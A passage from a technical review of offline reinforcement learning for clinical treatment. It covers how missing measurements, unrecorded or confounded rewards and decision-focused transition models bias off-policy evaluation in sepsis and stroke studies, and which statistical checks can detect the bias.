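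Ordinary importance sampling scored the policies at about −0.5, but every check subtracts at least 1, so no patient's total should be above −1. This error is a worse problem than the estimates' spread. It can happen when few patients match the new policy and the rest contribute almost zero, which is a high score when all rewards are negative. The experiment is good evidence that the absence of a measurement carries information, but it doesn't show whether indicators lead to better treatment.

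### What each remedy assumes

For the patient whose lactate fell unseen, the common remedies give the model different inputs at hour 4:

| Remedy | Input at hour 4 | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Carried-forward value alone | 4 | Lactate has not changed since the last test |
| Added indicator | 4, not measured now | Doctors will keep ordering tests for the same reasons |
| Added time since last measurement | 4, measured 4 hours ago | The same, and old values lose relevance as they did in the training data |
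| Multiple imputation | Several plausible values, such as 3.1, 3.4 and 3.8 | Recorded data explain who went untested |

A missingness indicator lets the model distinguish a carried-forward 4 from a measured one. The model still learns that the drug leads to "4, not measured", but the Bellman update includes the value of that state, which reflects the 3 that follows. The drug therefore gets its credit one step late. This works only if the state also includes the last treatment. Otherwise, patients who did and didn't receive the drug share the same "4, not measured" state, and the model averages over them.

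In multiple imputation, the analyst draws several plausible values for each blank, estimates the transition model once for each completed dataset, and combines the estimates. The spread among the estimates measures the uncertainty that the gaps add. The draws can use the later lactate reading of 3, which helps estimate the drug's effect. But a doctor at hour 4 doesn't have that reading yet, so a policy in use needs another way to fill the blank. The draws will also be biased if lactate is missing not at random.

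medDreamer's mask is a set of such indicators, and its time gaps work like a clock for each variable. For the lactate above, the clock shows 4 hours at hour 4 and 8 hours at hour 8, when the new result arrives. The network also models interactions between pairs of variables, so an old lactate could count for more in a patient with low blood pressure. During training it ignores reconstruction errors wherever a value is missing, and so never learns to reproduce an analyst's guess.

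The scores fell when Xu and colleagues replaced the special input module with an ordinary encoder and filled-in values. However, they removed the mask, the clock and the interactions together, and they did not test the obvious simple alternative of carrying values forward and adding indicators. The headline results are weaker evidence about missing data, because much of the estimated reduction in mortality also appeared with Dreamer, a general-purpose world model without the module. Estimated mortality for sepsis was 14.25% with the module, 15.37% with Dreamer and 23.44% under clinicians. For ventilation, it was 12.44%, 13.96% and 18.27%, respectively.

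The size of the gain is uncertain. Xu and colleagues claim a reduction of 11.19 points for sepsis, but their table gives 9.19. The two reductions in the table are 39% and 32% in relative terms, but the survey *World Models* (2026) reports them as 20.9% and 16.0%, possibly because it used another version of the paper.

### Records that stop because the patient got better

Indicators and imputation handle values missing within a record. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Off-Policy Evaluation Under Nonignorable Missing Data*, address records that end early, where the next state is missing along with any reward computed from it. "Nonignorable" means missing not at random. They prove that evaluating a policy from only the observed steps is still valid in large samples if the recorded data explain who dropped out, but can be biased if dropout depends on the unseen next state.

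As an invented example, 200 patients in similar condition receive the same treatment and 100 of them improve. Half of those who improve leave intensive care before the next measurement, while everyone else stays. The record then contains 50 improved patients out of 150, or 33% instead of 50%. The remedy is to weight each remaining patient by

1 / (1 − λ)

where λ is the probability of dropping out, given the state, the treatment and what happened next. Here λ is 0.5 for patients who improved, so each of the 50 counts twice and the estimate returns to 100 out of 200.

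The difficulty is to estimate λ when the outcomes of those who left are unknown. For this Wang and colleagues need a *shadow variable*, which helps to predict the next state but has no further connection with dropout once that state is known. Suppose the patients' previous scores for consciousness have this property:

| Previous score | Patients | Improved and still recorded | Not improved and still recorded | Left |
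|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 100 | 35 | 30 | 35 |
| Low | 100 | 15 | 70 | 15 |

Let w be the weight of an improved patient and v the weight of any other. The patients' weights in each row must add up to the original 100, so 35w + 30v = 100 and 15w + 70v = 100. The only solution is w = 2 and v = 1. These are the correct weights, and the analyst has found them without learning what happened to anyone who left.

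The method also needs a correctly specified model of dropout, and every kind of patient must have some chance of staying in the record. Wang and colleagues note that analysts cannot tell from the data alone whether dropout is ignorable, so they have to argue it from medical knowledge. In the sepsis application, the shadow variable was the previous consciousness score. That choice is debatable, because a doctor might well keep a patient who woke up only a few hours ago. The equations could then still have a solution, but the weights would be wrong. Wang and colleagues recommend varying the choice of shadow variable to see how much the result changes.

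When the assumptions hold, the correction works well. In simulations with 1,000 patients and ten steps, the uncorrected estimate was too low by 0.61, and its 95% intervals contained the true value only 82% of the time. This coverage was 90% with 500 patients, so more data made the intervals less trustworthy. The corrected estimate was off by about 0.02, with 94% coverage. The researchers also took 4,490 complete sepsis records and deleted the ends using their own rule. One policy's estimated value fell from 2.16 to 1.44, then rose to 2.23 after correction. The ranking of the four policies stayed the same throughout.

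On the original sepsis data, where about 72% of patients had incomplete records, the correction raised the four estimates by only 0.02 to 0.11, with standard errors of 0.3 to 0.6. The true dropout rule is unknown for these data, so the change could be small because there was little bias to correct or because the shadow variable was poor.

The method does not handle gaps within a record, which Wang and colleagues leave to future work. Their sepsis data contain carried-forward values, and their reward depends partly on the change in lactate. By their formula, a fall in lactate from 4 to 3 adds about 7.6 points. In the lactate example, the formula would assign those points to the patient's 4 hours without the drug.

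### When doctors change how they order tests

A drug's effect on lactate should be much the same next year or in another hospital, but doctors' reasons for ordering a lactate test may differ. Suppose doctors test the 200 of 1,000 patients who look ill, and 60 of them die, compared with 40 of the 800 untested patients. A model that includes an indicator of whether lactate was measured learns a mortality of 30% for tested patients and 5% for the others. Then the hospital introduces a rule that every patient gets a lactate test on arrival. The patients are no sicker than before, but a model that relied on the indicator alone would now predict 300 deaths among 1,000 patients instead of 100. A model that also uses the lactate results would make a smaller error, since many of the new results would be normal, but it learned the risk associated with a normal result from patients who already looked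 ill.

A drop in testing is more dangerous than a rise. If a laboratory shortage forces the ward to test less, some very sick patients will go untested, and the model will predict from the missing results that they are stable. A policy computed from the model may then withhold treatment. Using the time since the last measurement as an input has the same weakness. So does medDreamer, because its roll-outs start from a latent state that already reflects how the doctors in the training data ordered tests.

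Testing on held-out patients from the same hospital and years would not expose this error either. Leaving out the indicators makes the model less dependent on those habits, but it also removes evidence of what the doctors suspected, and the carried-forward 4 again looks the same as a measured one.

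## Rewards that are unrecorded or measure the wrong thing

A patient's record can contain every lactate value and still lack the outcome that serves as the algorithm's reward. Wei, Qu and Miao (2026), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Missingness-Aware Policies in MDPs*, give the example of quality-of-life scores. Patients whose symptoms are getting worse are more likely to skip the questionnaire, while the hospital keeps recording their laboratory values and vital signs.

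Whether a missing or faulty reward harms the transition model depends on how the analyst fits it. The formula N(s, a, s′) / N(s, a) contains no reward, so the estimated transitions are the same whether the analyst knows all of the outcomes or none. *POPCORN* (Futoma, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2020) describes the usual two-stage procedure, in which the analyst fits the transitions to the observations and then solves for a policy, estimating the reward in a separate regression. A faulty reward then leads to wrong values and a wrong policy, but the simulated blood pressures are no less accurate, so a clinician who reads the roll-outs will not notice the fault.

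This separation does not hold if outcomes are themselves states, as in the AI Clinician. A patient whose outcome is unknown has no last transition in the data, so any bias in which outcomes get recorded also biases the transition model. Discharge causes such a bias because a patient who leaves hospital alive may die at home without the hospital recording the death. The separation also fails in decision-focused learning, where the analyst chooses the transition model based on the reward that its policy earns.

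### How selective recording reverses a ranking

Suppose 100 similar patients receive treatment A and another 100 receive treatment B, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. A succeeds in 60% of cases and B in 50%. The hospital records A's successes and failures at the same rate, but it records 90% of B's successes and 40% of B's failures.

| Treatment B | Patients | Outcome recorded |
|---|---|---|
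| Success | 50 | 45 |
| Failure | 50 | 20 |
| Total | 100 | 65 |

Among the recorded outcomes, B succeeds in 45 of 65 cases, or 69%. It therefore appears 9 points better than A, when it is actually 10 points worse. The size of the error follows from a simple rule:

recorded odds of success = true odds × (recording rate for successes / recording rate for failures)

B's true odds of success are 1, but the hospital records B's successes at 2.25 times the rate of its failures (0.9/0.4), so B's recorded odds are 2.25. A's odds are 1.5, so B looks better than A whenever that ratio exceeds 1.5. As with a hidden confounder, neither more patients nor held-out data from the same hospital would reveal the error.

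Simple ways of filling in the missing outcomes do not help either, because B still appears better than A in every case. If the analyst uses the average of B's recorded outcomes, B's estimated success rate is 69% again. If she enters zero, the result depends on the scale of the reward. Suppose A's outcomes are also known for 65 patients. On a scale from 0 to 1, a zero counts as a failure, and the apparent success rates fall to 39% for A and 45% for B. On a scale from −100 to +100, a zero is halfway between success and failure, and the averages are 13 for A and 25 for B, when the true values are 20 and 0.

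### Recovering the reward from the next state

The correction for early dropout in the previous section required analysts to choose a shadow variable by medical judgement, because the next state was missing along with the reward. When only the reward is missing, Wei and colleagues use the next state as the shadow variable. Suppose that 80% of patients for whom treatment B succeeds are well at the next visit, but only 30% of those for whom it fails are.

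| Treatment B | Recorded, then well | Recorded, then ill | Unrecorded, then well | Unrecorded, then ill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 36 | 9 | 4 | 1 |
| Failure | 6 | 14 | 9 | 21 |

Predicting the 35 unrecorded outcomes from the patients' next states still gives an estimate of 65% for B. The analyst knows only that 13 of these patients were well and 22 were ill. Among the recorded patients, 36 of the 42 who were well had succeeded (86%), as had 9 of the 23 who were ill (39%). Applying these rates to the unrecorded patients predicts about 20 successes, but there were only 5. The rates are too high for the unrecorded patients because the hospital recorded so few failures.

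The opposite fractions have no such error. Of the recorded successes, 36 of 45 were later well, and of the recorded failures, 6 of 20 were. These are the true 80% and 30%, because the chance of recording depends on the outcome and not on what happened afterwards. Wei and colleagues build on these fractions with a *bridge function*, which assigns a number b to each next state so that, for any true reward r, the average of b equals r:

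E[b(s, a, S′) | R = r, s, a] = r

For treatment B there are two rewards and therefore two equations:

0.8 × b(well) + 0.2 × b(ill) = 1

0.3 × b(well) + 0.7 × b(ill) = 0

The solution is b(well) = 1.4 and b(ill) = −0.6. No patient can have a reward of 1.4 or −0.6, so these numbers are useless for an individual, but their errors cancel over many patients. The analyst keeps the recorded rewards and fills the blanks with b, which gives the correct total of 45 + 13 × 1.4 − 22 × 0.6 = 50 successes among 100 patients.

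The calculation works only if the analyst keeps the patients without a recorded reward. If she deletes them, 42 of the remaining 65 are well at the next visit, and the transition model predicts a 65% chance of being well instead of 55%. Missing rewards can therefore bias even a transition model that was fitted separately.

In hospital data the states are lists of measurements, so nobody can write out the equations. Wei and colleagues fit b together with a second function, which they use to search for combinations of reward, state and treatment where b is wrong on average. Using only the steps with a recorded reward, they adjust b until the search finds little error, and then fill in the missing rewards. Finally, they run fitted Q-evaluation from the last step to the first. The policy under evaluation can depend on whether the previous reward was missing, for example by lowering the dose when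 the last result is unknown.

### What the bridge function assumes

The main assumption is that the next state does not affect whether the reward is recorded, once the state, the treatment and the reward itself are known. A clinic that collects questionnaires at the next visit could easily violate this, because patients who are ill that day may not fill one in. Suppose the hospital still records 20 of B's 50 failures, but 10 come from the 15 patients who were well and 10 from the 35 who were ill. Patients who were well then make up 50% of the recorded failures instead of 30%. The bridge values become about 1.67 and −1.67, and the estimate for B is 17%, which is further from the true 50% than the uncorrected 69%.

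The next state must also say enough about the reward. The gap between the two bridge values is

b(well) − b(ill) = 1 / [P(well | success) − P(well | failure)]

With 80% and 30% the gap is 2. With 55% and 45% it would be 10, and a small error in either percentage would greatly change the estimate. Two next states also cannot separate three levels of reward, since they give only two equations for three unknowns. Every reward must have some chance of being recorded, or the analyst could not learn what usually follows it. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that unobserved factors may still influence which rewards are missing, and they leave to future work how much such factors would change the estimate.

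### Results on simulated and real patients

Wei and colleagues first tested the method in a simulation designed to satisfy its main assumption. The simulation had two state variables, two treatments and up to 2,048 patients, and high rewards were more likely to be recorded. With 20%, 40% or 80% of rewards missing, the method's error kept shrinking as the number of patients grew, while estimates from recorded rewards alone levelled off at a wrong value. Filling in missing rewards by regression did worst over long courses, because each step's error entered the calculation for the step before it. The method's advantage was much smaller when the reward was a nearly linear function of the state, and with 80% missing, regression did about as well.

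The second test used 13,943 sepsis patients from MIMIC-III, each with ten 4-hour steps. The reward was the fall in the SOFA score, which measures organ failure. The data had no missing rewards, so Wei and colleagues deleted some, mostly low ones, and compared each estimate with the result of fitted Q-evaluation on the complete rewards.

| Rewards deleted | Complete rewards | Bridge function | Recorded rewards only | Blanks filled by regression |
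|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.94 | 2.99 | 4.54 | 6.22 |
| 40% | 2.81 | 3.39 | 5.81 | 9.55 |
| 60% | 2.46 | 3.81 | 7.33 | 13.17 |
| 80% | 2.32 | 4.98 | 11.76 | 20.02 |

The bridge function did best in every row, and with 20% of rewards missing it was almost exact. With 80% missing, its estimate was more than twice the reference value, although Wei and colleagues describe it as close to the reference under severe missingness. The estimate also rose as more rewards went missing, whereas the reference value fell because the policy lowers doses after a missing reward. The standard errors, about 0.03, do not reflect this inaccuracy.

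The test was also easier than the clinical problem, where a reward such as a quality-of-life score cannot be calculated exactly from the state. In the test, the SOFA score is one of the 48 features in the state, so subtracting the next score from the current one gives the missing reward. That subtraction is a valid bridge function, but the fitted network was still far from it when most rewards were missing.

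### A reward that mostly measures how ill the patient was

A reward can be recorded for every patient and still measure treatment poorly. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, August 2026) examined drugs that prevent blood clots after a stroke. The data came from a Korean registry of 129,033 patients at 20 hospitals, of whom 44,894 had been admitted since April 2018 and had a recorded outcome after three months. The algorithm, a form of conservative Q-learning, chose among six drug combinations during the acute phase and again at discharge. Conservative Q-learning is a model-free method that lowers the estimated value of treatments that are rare in the data.

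The main reward was the modified Rankin Scale at three months, which runs from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death). Rhee divided it by 6 and reversed the sign, then added a penalty for death and a bonus for a very good recovery. A smaller reward after the first step depended on how stroke severity had changed within 24 hours. That measurement was missing for about 80% of patients, and Rhee set the smaller reward to zero for them.

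The policy appeared to do better than the doctors by 0.0069 (p = 0.048) under fitted Q-evaluation. The gain rose to 0.0101 (p = 0.0002) with an additional penalty for patients who got markedly worse within 72 hours. One point on the Rankin scale is worth 0.167, so even the larger gain is only about 0.06 of a point per patient.

Rhee suspected that the reward mainly reflected how severe each stroke had been on arrival. To test this, Rhee trained a model to predict the Rankin score from the patient's features without the treatments, and used the predicted score minus the actual score as the reward. A patient with a predicted score of 4 and an actual score of 3 gets a positive reward, while a patient with a mild stroke who recovers exactly as expected gets zero. The prediction explained 70% of the variation in outcomes. Applying this correction to both the final reward and early worsening reduced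 the gain from 0.0101 to 0.0025 (p = 0.291). When Rhee corrected only the final reward, the policy appeared worse than the doctors, at −0.0065. The same correction with outcomes after one year, available for 35,744 patients, reduced the gain from 0.0133 to −0.0004.

Rhee calls this problem reward-embedded confounding, because the reward contains information about prognosis that the evaluation wrongly counts as a benefit of treatment. However, the drop is harder to interpret than this suggests, because no policy can change a patient's prognosis on arrival. Subtracting that prognosis shifts the average reward by the same amount under the policy and under the doctors, so with exact estimates, the difference between the doctors and any fixed policy would stay the same.

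Something else must therefore have changed. The corrected reward leaves out the separate terms for death and good recovery, and training on a different reward can produce a different policy. The prognosis model also used 743 features, while the policy's state had 421, so the subtraction may have removed differences in severity that the state did not capture. That would be another case of a covariate missing from the state. Whatever the cause, a gain that can become a loss when the reward is defined differently is weak evidence for the policy.

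The correction may also remove part of the real treatment effect. Rhee estimates that it absorbs at most 27% of it. But Rhee lists disability at discharge and length of stay among the features removed from the policy's state, and mentions removing only the treatments from the prognosis model. If the prognosis model used those two features, which early treatment can affect, the correction subtracted part of that treatment's effect along with the prognosis.

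The Rankin scale may have been the wrong measure because, as Rhee notes, these drugs mainly prevent further strokes and do less for recovery from the first. Rhee therefore also compared treatments directly on recurrent ischaemic strokes, those caused by a blocked artery, in 32,583 patients. None of the three comparisons showed a significant reduction.

### Three estimates of the same policy

The study also includes a large comparison of methods for estimating a policy's value. The simplest method uses the Q-values that the algorithm learned during training. Across about 450 training runs, the gains estimated this way were 5 to 131 times as large as those estimated by fitted Q-evaluation. One likely reason is that the algorithm picks the treatment with the highest Q-value, so it tends to pick treatments whose values are overestimated. Fitted Q-evaluation avoids this selection because it estimates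 the value of a policy that is already fixed.

Importance sampling gave no usable estimate because its effective sample size was about 94 of 44,894 patients (0.21%) and its largest weight was close to 10¹⁵. For the standard reward, a doubly robust estimate with capped weights differed from fitted Q-evaluation by 0.055, eight times the supposed gain of 0.0069. For the reward corrected for prognosis, the difference was 0.007, which Rhee counts as agreement, but the gain was only 0.0033. Nobody treated patients under the policy, so the comparison shows how much the methods disagree but cannot establish that fitted Q-evaluation was right.

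### The six-step checklist

Rhee turned these experiences into a checklist for studies that claim to improve on doctors:

| Step | Check | Result in the stroke study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Report fitted Q-evaluation, and do not rely on the algorithm's own Q-values if they are at least twice as large | 5 to 131 times as large |
| 2 | Require an effective sample size of at least 10% of patients for importance sampling | 0.21% |
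| 3 | Calculate how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to explain the gain (the E-value) | 18.37 for the gain of 0.0101 |
| 4 | Remove baseline prognosis from the reward and estimate the gain again | Gain fell to 0.0025 |
| 5 | Compare with methods outside reinforcement learning | Estimated effect of statins fell by 75% after the same correction |
| 6 | Check whether results are stable across subgroups | Larger effects in severe strokes; differences between hospitals disappeared |

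Step 4 takes little effort and can expose a fragile result, as it did here. Step 3 is much less useful in the form Rhee gives it. An E-value is normally calculated from the size of an effect, but Rhee calculates it from the gain divided by its standard error, so it grows as the estimate becomes more precise. The same gain of 0.0101 has an E-value of 18, 36 or 302, depending on how many of the 15 evaluation runs one counts as independent.

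Rhee applied the checklist to three well-known studies, including the AI Clinician, and found that none had reported fitted Q-evaluation. This leaves a gap in their evidence, but it does not show that the AI Clinician's gain was inflated in the way that learned Q-values are, because its researchers used importance sampling. Rhee derived the checklist's steps from this one registry after seeing the results, and acknowledges that nobody has validated them elsewhere.

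The six steps don't include checking whether outcomes are missing selectively, so a study could pass the whole checklist with rewards recorded as unevenly as treatment B's. The stroke study excluded about 4,900 patients because they had no three-month score, and their strokes had been more severe, averaging 6.8 on the severity scale compared with 4.0 for the rest. The bridge function would help little in this registry because 98.3% of the state features hardly change between the two steps. The only clinical measurement that does change is the 24-hour severity score, which is usually missing.

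### Transition models fitted to serve a reward

A simple transition model cannot get everything right, and the analyst has to decide which errors matter. Counting and similar methods choose the model that best predicts the data. Futoma and colleagues showed in 2020 why this can lead to poor decisions. In one of their games, a player listens for a tiger behind one of two doors and gets two readings, a noisy clue to the safe door and a less noisy signal that means nothing. A model with only two states predicts the readings best if it uses both states for the meaningless signal. Futoma and colleagues therefore chose the model that maximises

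log-likelihood of the data + λ × estimated value of the resulting policy

With λ = 0, this is the usual two-stage procedure. As λ increases, the transition model depends more on the reward, and policies improved in the games tested. But the estimated value comes from recorded rewards, so if those are recorded selectively or measure the wrong thing, the error also enters the transition probabilities.

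*Decision-Focused Model-based Reinforcement Learning for Reward Transfer* (Sharma, Parbhoo and colleagues, 2023) examines what happens when the reward later changes. In its simplest example, a step moves an agent 1.5 units in one direction or 5 units in another, but the model has to use a single number for both. If the reward depends only on the first direction, the decision-focused model settles near 1.5, which suits that reward but is far too low for the second direction. A new reward might also favour moving in the second direction up to position 13, with a heavy penalty beyond it. The model would then predict that eight steps lead safely to position 12, when the third step would actually reach 15 and incur the penalty.

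The same thing can happen with patients if an outcome is missing from the reward. Sharma and colleagues used 5,939 intensive-care stays with low blood pressure from MIMIC-IV and fitted a model to a reward for blood pressure and kidney function. When they used the same model to plan for a reward based on oxygen levels and consciousness, its estimated performance dropped considerably. The first reward had not penalised wrong predictions about consciousness.

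Their remedy is to fit the model to the average over a range of rewards, while requiring it to still perform well under the original one. In the hospital data, this gave the best estimated results across the range, though those estimates came from importance sampling. In a simulation of chemotherapy for brain tumours, it reduced tumour size by about 35% when patients could have only four to six doses, compared with 20% for the model fitted to one reward. The remedy helps only with rewards within the range that clinicians specify beforehand, so an outcome they don't think to include has no more influence on the model than before.

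Both kinds of decision-focused model also learned false relationships. In the tumour simulation, the drug concentration at the next step depends on the current concentration and on whether the patient gets a dose. The model fitted to the data recovered this relationship, with a coefficient of zero for elapsed time. The coefficient for time was −0.10 in the model fitted to one reward and +0.13 in the model fitted to a range of rewards. Their typical errors in predicting concentration were 3.9 and 1.7, compared with 0.14 for the model fitted to the data. Sharma and colleagues argue that the +0.13 is useful because it makes the policy more cautious with the drug late in treatment.

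Sharma and colleagues warn that their method may learn incorrect relationships when features or rewards are missing, and they rely on clinicians to spot those that make no sense. But the method also accepts false relationships if they improve the policy, so a clinician who finds a strange coefficient cannot tell whether it comes from a gap in the records or from the method itself. Fitting a second model to the data alone would help, because a relationship that is strange in both models is more likely to come from the records.

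Some later systems, such as medDreamer, also use the latent state to predict both the reward and the measurements, so a faulty reward can affect their simulated patients too. Wei and colleagues and Rhee both work without a transition model, so their 2026 results don't show how well a transition model fitted to a flawed reward would work once the reward was corrected.

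## What statistical checks can and cannot detect

In the worked example with hidden severity, 67% of treated patients and 80% of untreated patients recovered, although the treatment helped. The same percentages could arise if doctors chose half of the 1,000 patients at random for treatment, no covariate was missing, and the treatment was harmful.

| | Hidden-severity world | Harmful-treatment world |
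|---|---|---|
| Basis of the doctors' choice | Severity that nobody charted | Chance |
| Recorded recovery, treated | 67% | 67% |
| Recorded recovery, untreated | 80% | 80% |
| Recovery if doctors treat everyone | 77.5% | 67% |
| Recovery if doctors treat nobody | 65% | 80% |

All of these patients share one recorded state, so a one-step record adds only the treatment and the outcome. In both worlds, 33.5% of patients receive treatment and recover, 16.5% receive it and do not recover, 40% recover without it, and 10% neither receive it nor recover. Any such dataset is therefore equally likely in both worlds, and by Bayes' rule

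P(hidden severity | data) / P(harmful treatment | data) = P(hidden severity) / P(harmful treatment)

An analyst who thought one world nine times as likely as the other before seeing the data should still think so afterwards, however many patients there are. Accuracy, calibration and all other fit statistics depend only on the model's predictions and those four percentages, so they cannot distinguish the worlds either. *Detecting Hidden Confounding In Observational Data Using Multiple Environments* (Karlsson and Krijthe, 2022) makes the general point that nobody can verify the absence of hidden confounding from a single dataset.

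The usual checks are still worth running because they detect other errors, and a few use new data that can distinguish the two worlds.

| Check | Input | Calculation | Can reveal | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out one-step prediction | Patients left out of the fitting | Predicted minus recorded next states | Overfitting, too little data | Hidden confounding |
| Roll-outs under the behaviour policy | Starting states, estimated clinicians' choices | Simulated minus recorded outcomes at each step | Errors that build up over time | Hidden confounding, errors that cancel |
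| Calibration by subgroup | Held-out patients grouped by recorded covariates | Average prediction minus recorded rate in each group | Errors that cancel across all patients | Unrecorded differences within a group |
| Testing at another hospital | Records from elsewhere | The same error measures | Dependence on local patients or habits | Confounding common to both hospitals |
| Negative control | A variable that treatment cannot affect | Apparent effect of treatment on it | Hidden differences between treated and untreated patients | Hidden covariates unrelated to the control |
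| Off-policy evaluation | Rewards, estimated behaviour policy | Estimated value of the new policy | Policies that few recorded patients followed | Hidden confounding |

### Held-out prediction

Held-out error also changes little when a model learns the effect of treatment. In both worlds, a model that ignores treatment predicts 73.5% recovery for everybody and has a root-mean-square error of 0.441. A model that uses treatment has an error of 0.437. Modeling a 13-point difference in recovery, which would matter a great deal to patients, reduces the error by about 1%.

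Park, Sivaraman and Perer (2024), in *How Consistent Are Clinicians?*, measured how much treatment contributes to prediction in sepsis. They used hourly data from 33,779 patients in two American databases, MIMIC-IV and eICU, and trained 81 neural networks to predict the change in three severity scores 6, 12 and 18 hours ahead. Some networks received the patient's state and the later doses of fluid and vasopressor, some only the state, and some only the doses. The researchers then tested each network on held-out patients four times, with the true doses, with zeros, with doses shuffled between patients, and with the average dose for everyone.

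The true doses hardly improved the predictions. Errors with true, zero and shuffled doses were within 0.05 standard deviations of each other for two of the scores and within 0.1 for the third. Only the constant average dose clearly raised the error, probably because no real patient is treated that way. Networks trained without any doses did about as well as those trained with them.

Park and colleagues suspected that doctors treat similar patients too similarly for differences in outcome to appear. But the models they trained to predict doses from the patient's state performed poorly, especially several hours ahead, so doses do vary among similar patients. They conclude that this variation is too small to have a measurable effect, but allow that imputation may have smoothed the data or that the networks may have failed to use the doses well. They also say unrecorded patient variables may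 cause the differences in outcome.

Hidden confounding could produce the same null result. In the worked example, if doctors treat about 65% of severe patients and 35% of mild ones, the benefit disappears from the records and treatment adds nothing to the prediction. The study is therefore weak evidence that treatment makes little difference in sepsis, but much better evidence that a model can predict severity well without having learned what treatment does.

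*Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* (Wu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model proposes sepsis treatments, uses a transition model to predict the patient's next state under each, and then chooses a treatment. The researchers divided 20,092 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-IV into training, validation and test sets and compared four network designs for the transition model. A transformer predicted best on all four measures, with an average error of 0.292 for the next state, compared with 0.316 for the simplest network. All four networks received the treatments as input, so these errors do not show how much the treatments contributed to the predictions.

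Better prediction did not reliably lead to a better policy score. The policy trained with the transformer had the highest doubly robust estimate (12.06, against 10.01 with the simplest network) but the lowest estimate from importance sampling that weights each step separately (22.10, against 23.40). Wu and colleagues see a tendency for more accurate models to improve two of their three policy scores, but the network with the second-lowest state error produced the lowest value on both of those scores.

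### Roll-outs and subgroups

Epidemiologists who use the g-formula have a version of the roll-out check called the natural course. *Hypothetical blood-pressure-lowering interventions and risk of stroke and dementia* describes a simulation that skips the step that would set each simulated person's treatment, so treatment follows past practice. If the simulated risk differs from the observed risk, at least one of the fitted models is wrong.

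Agreement between simulated and observed outcomes is less informative than disagreement. *Applying a hypothetical strategy to the intercurrent event of non-adherence*, a reanalysis of a drug trial, combined models of treatment, adherence, side effects and outcome to reproduce one observed average, and errors in several such models can cancel out. Agreement also does not rule out hidden confounding. *Predicting disease progression under a "treatment-naive" counterfactual scenario* uses the natural course to look for misspecified models but lists the absence of unmeasured confounding as a separate assumption. In each of the two worlds, roll-outs under the behaviour policy predict 73.5% recovery, the same rate as among the recorded patients.

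The check is more sensitive if the analyst compares every step instead of only the last. In the earlier example with frail and robust patients, the model fitted to all ten steps predicted 53% survival after ten steps. The true figure was 55%, so the prediction looks acceptable. But the model predicted 94% survival after the first step, when the true figure was 90%, and would have failed the check there.

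Calibration by subgroup makes a similar comparison between kinds of patients. A model that is too optimistic about older patients and too pessimistic about younger ones can be right on average, but grouping by age reveals both errors. The analyst cannot group by severity if nobody recorded it, but a clinician could read the notes of a sample of patients and classify them by hand. In the hidden-severity world, the model predicts 80% recovery for every untreated patient, while the untreated patients in the sample would have recovery rates of about 40% if severe and 90% if mild. This would show that severity affects recovery. To show that it is also a confounder, the analyst has to check how often doctors treated each group. In the same sample, they would have treated about 80% of severe patients and 20% of mild ones.

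### Other hospitals and negative controls

Suppose a second hospital has the same treatment effects and its doctors respond to severity in the same way, but 80% of its patients are severely ill instead of 50%. In the hidden-severity world, about 62% of its treated patients and 65% of its untreated patients recover. The first hospital's model predicted 67% and 80%, so its prediction for untreated patients is about 15 percentage points too high. In the harmful-treatment world, the recovery rates would be the same at both hospitals.

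The second hospital separates the two worlds only because the hospitals in the example differ only in their share of severe patients. Real hospitals also differ in equipment, staffing and record-keeping, any of which can make a model fail. If both hospitals had the same share of severe patients, the model would pass the test and still be wrong about treatment.

Karlsson and Krijthe turn this idea into a formal test for data from many hospitals. The second hospital treats 68% of its patients, compared with 50% at the first, and its recovery rates are lower among both treated and untreated patients. Across many such hospitals, one patient's treatment would help predict another patient's recovery in the same hospital, even after accounting for the other patient's own treatment and both patients' recorded covariates. Karlsson and Krijthe prove that this dependence appears only if there is a hidden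 confounder, provided that all hospitals share the same causal structure and their patient mix, treatment habits and treatment effects vary independently of one another.

The independence assumption is strong, and the test can raise a false alarm if, for example, hospitals that treat more patients also have better nurses. In simulations, some using real covariates from a dataset of twins, the test was correct in most cases, particularly when confounding caused a large bias. Karlsson and Krijthe also explain why comparing the estimated treatment effect between hospitals is not enough. A difference like the one here, between −13 and −3 points, indicates confounding only if the true effect is the same everywhere.

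A negative control can reveal hidden differences between patients within one hospital if the records contain a suitable variable outside the model's state. Suppose 60% of severe patients and 20% of mild ones arrived by ambulance. In the hidden-severity world, 52% of treated patients came by ambulance, compared with 28% of untreated ones. Treatment in intensive care cannot change how a patient reached the hospital, so this 24-point gap must come from a difference that existed before treatment. In the harmful-treatment world, the share would be about the same in both groups.

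The size of the false effect doesn't measure the size of the error in the recovery estimate, because severity may affect the two differently. A null result is informative only if the control is related to severity. Day of the week, for example, might be unrelated to severity and so show no effect even if severity biases the model. Analysts can apply the same logic to drugs with undisputed effects, as in the earlier tests where models wrongly learned that insulin raises glucose.

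### Off-policy evaluation

Off-policy evaluation estimates 80% recovery under a never-treat policy in both worlds, which is right in one and 15 points too high in the other. It is mainly useful as a check for showing how little evidence supports a policy. For example, Rhee found an effective sample size of 0.21% in the stroke registry. Komorowski and colleagues concede that where their policy and the doctors disagree, the data provide little evidence about which was right.

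*Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2019), a survey, points out that the estimate also depends on how accurately the analyst has estimated the behaviour policy. Comparing several estimators can expose errors in that policy estimate. *gfoRmula*, a paper on software for the g-formula, notes that estimators of the same quantity may disagree when the underlying models are somewhat wrong. Even if the estimators agree, the same hidden confounder may bias them all.

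Even an obviously bad policy can score well in off-policy evaluation, as the no-drug policy did in the dispute over the AI Clinician. Partly for this reason, *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (Nanayakkara, Clermont and colleagues, 2021) omits off-policy evaluation from its sepsis study.

In a more recent example, Wu and colleagues tested general-purpose language models on 725 sepsis courses and counted how often each recommended a high vasopressor dose for a patient whose blood pressure was already high. GPT-4.1-mini did so in 2.18% of its decisions, compared with 0.19% for clinicians. It still scored higher than the clinicians under both a doubly robust estimate (6.13 versus 5.06) and weighted importance sampling (6.59 versus 5.27). Access to the transition model made another model, Gemini-3-Flash, look worse under the doubly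 robust estimate, where its score fell from 8.17 to 4.05, but better under importance sampling, where it rose from 9.09 to 10.01.

### Covariate balance in sepsis records

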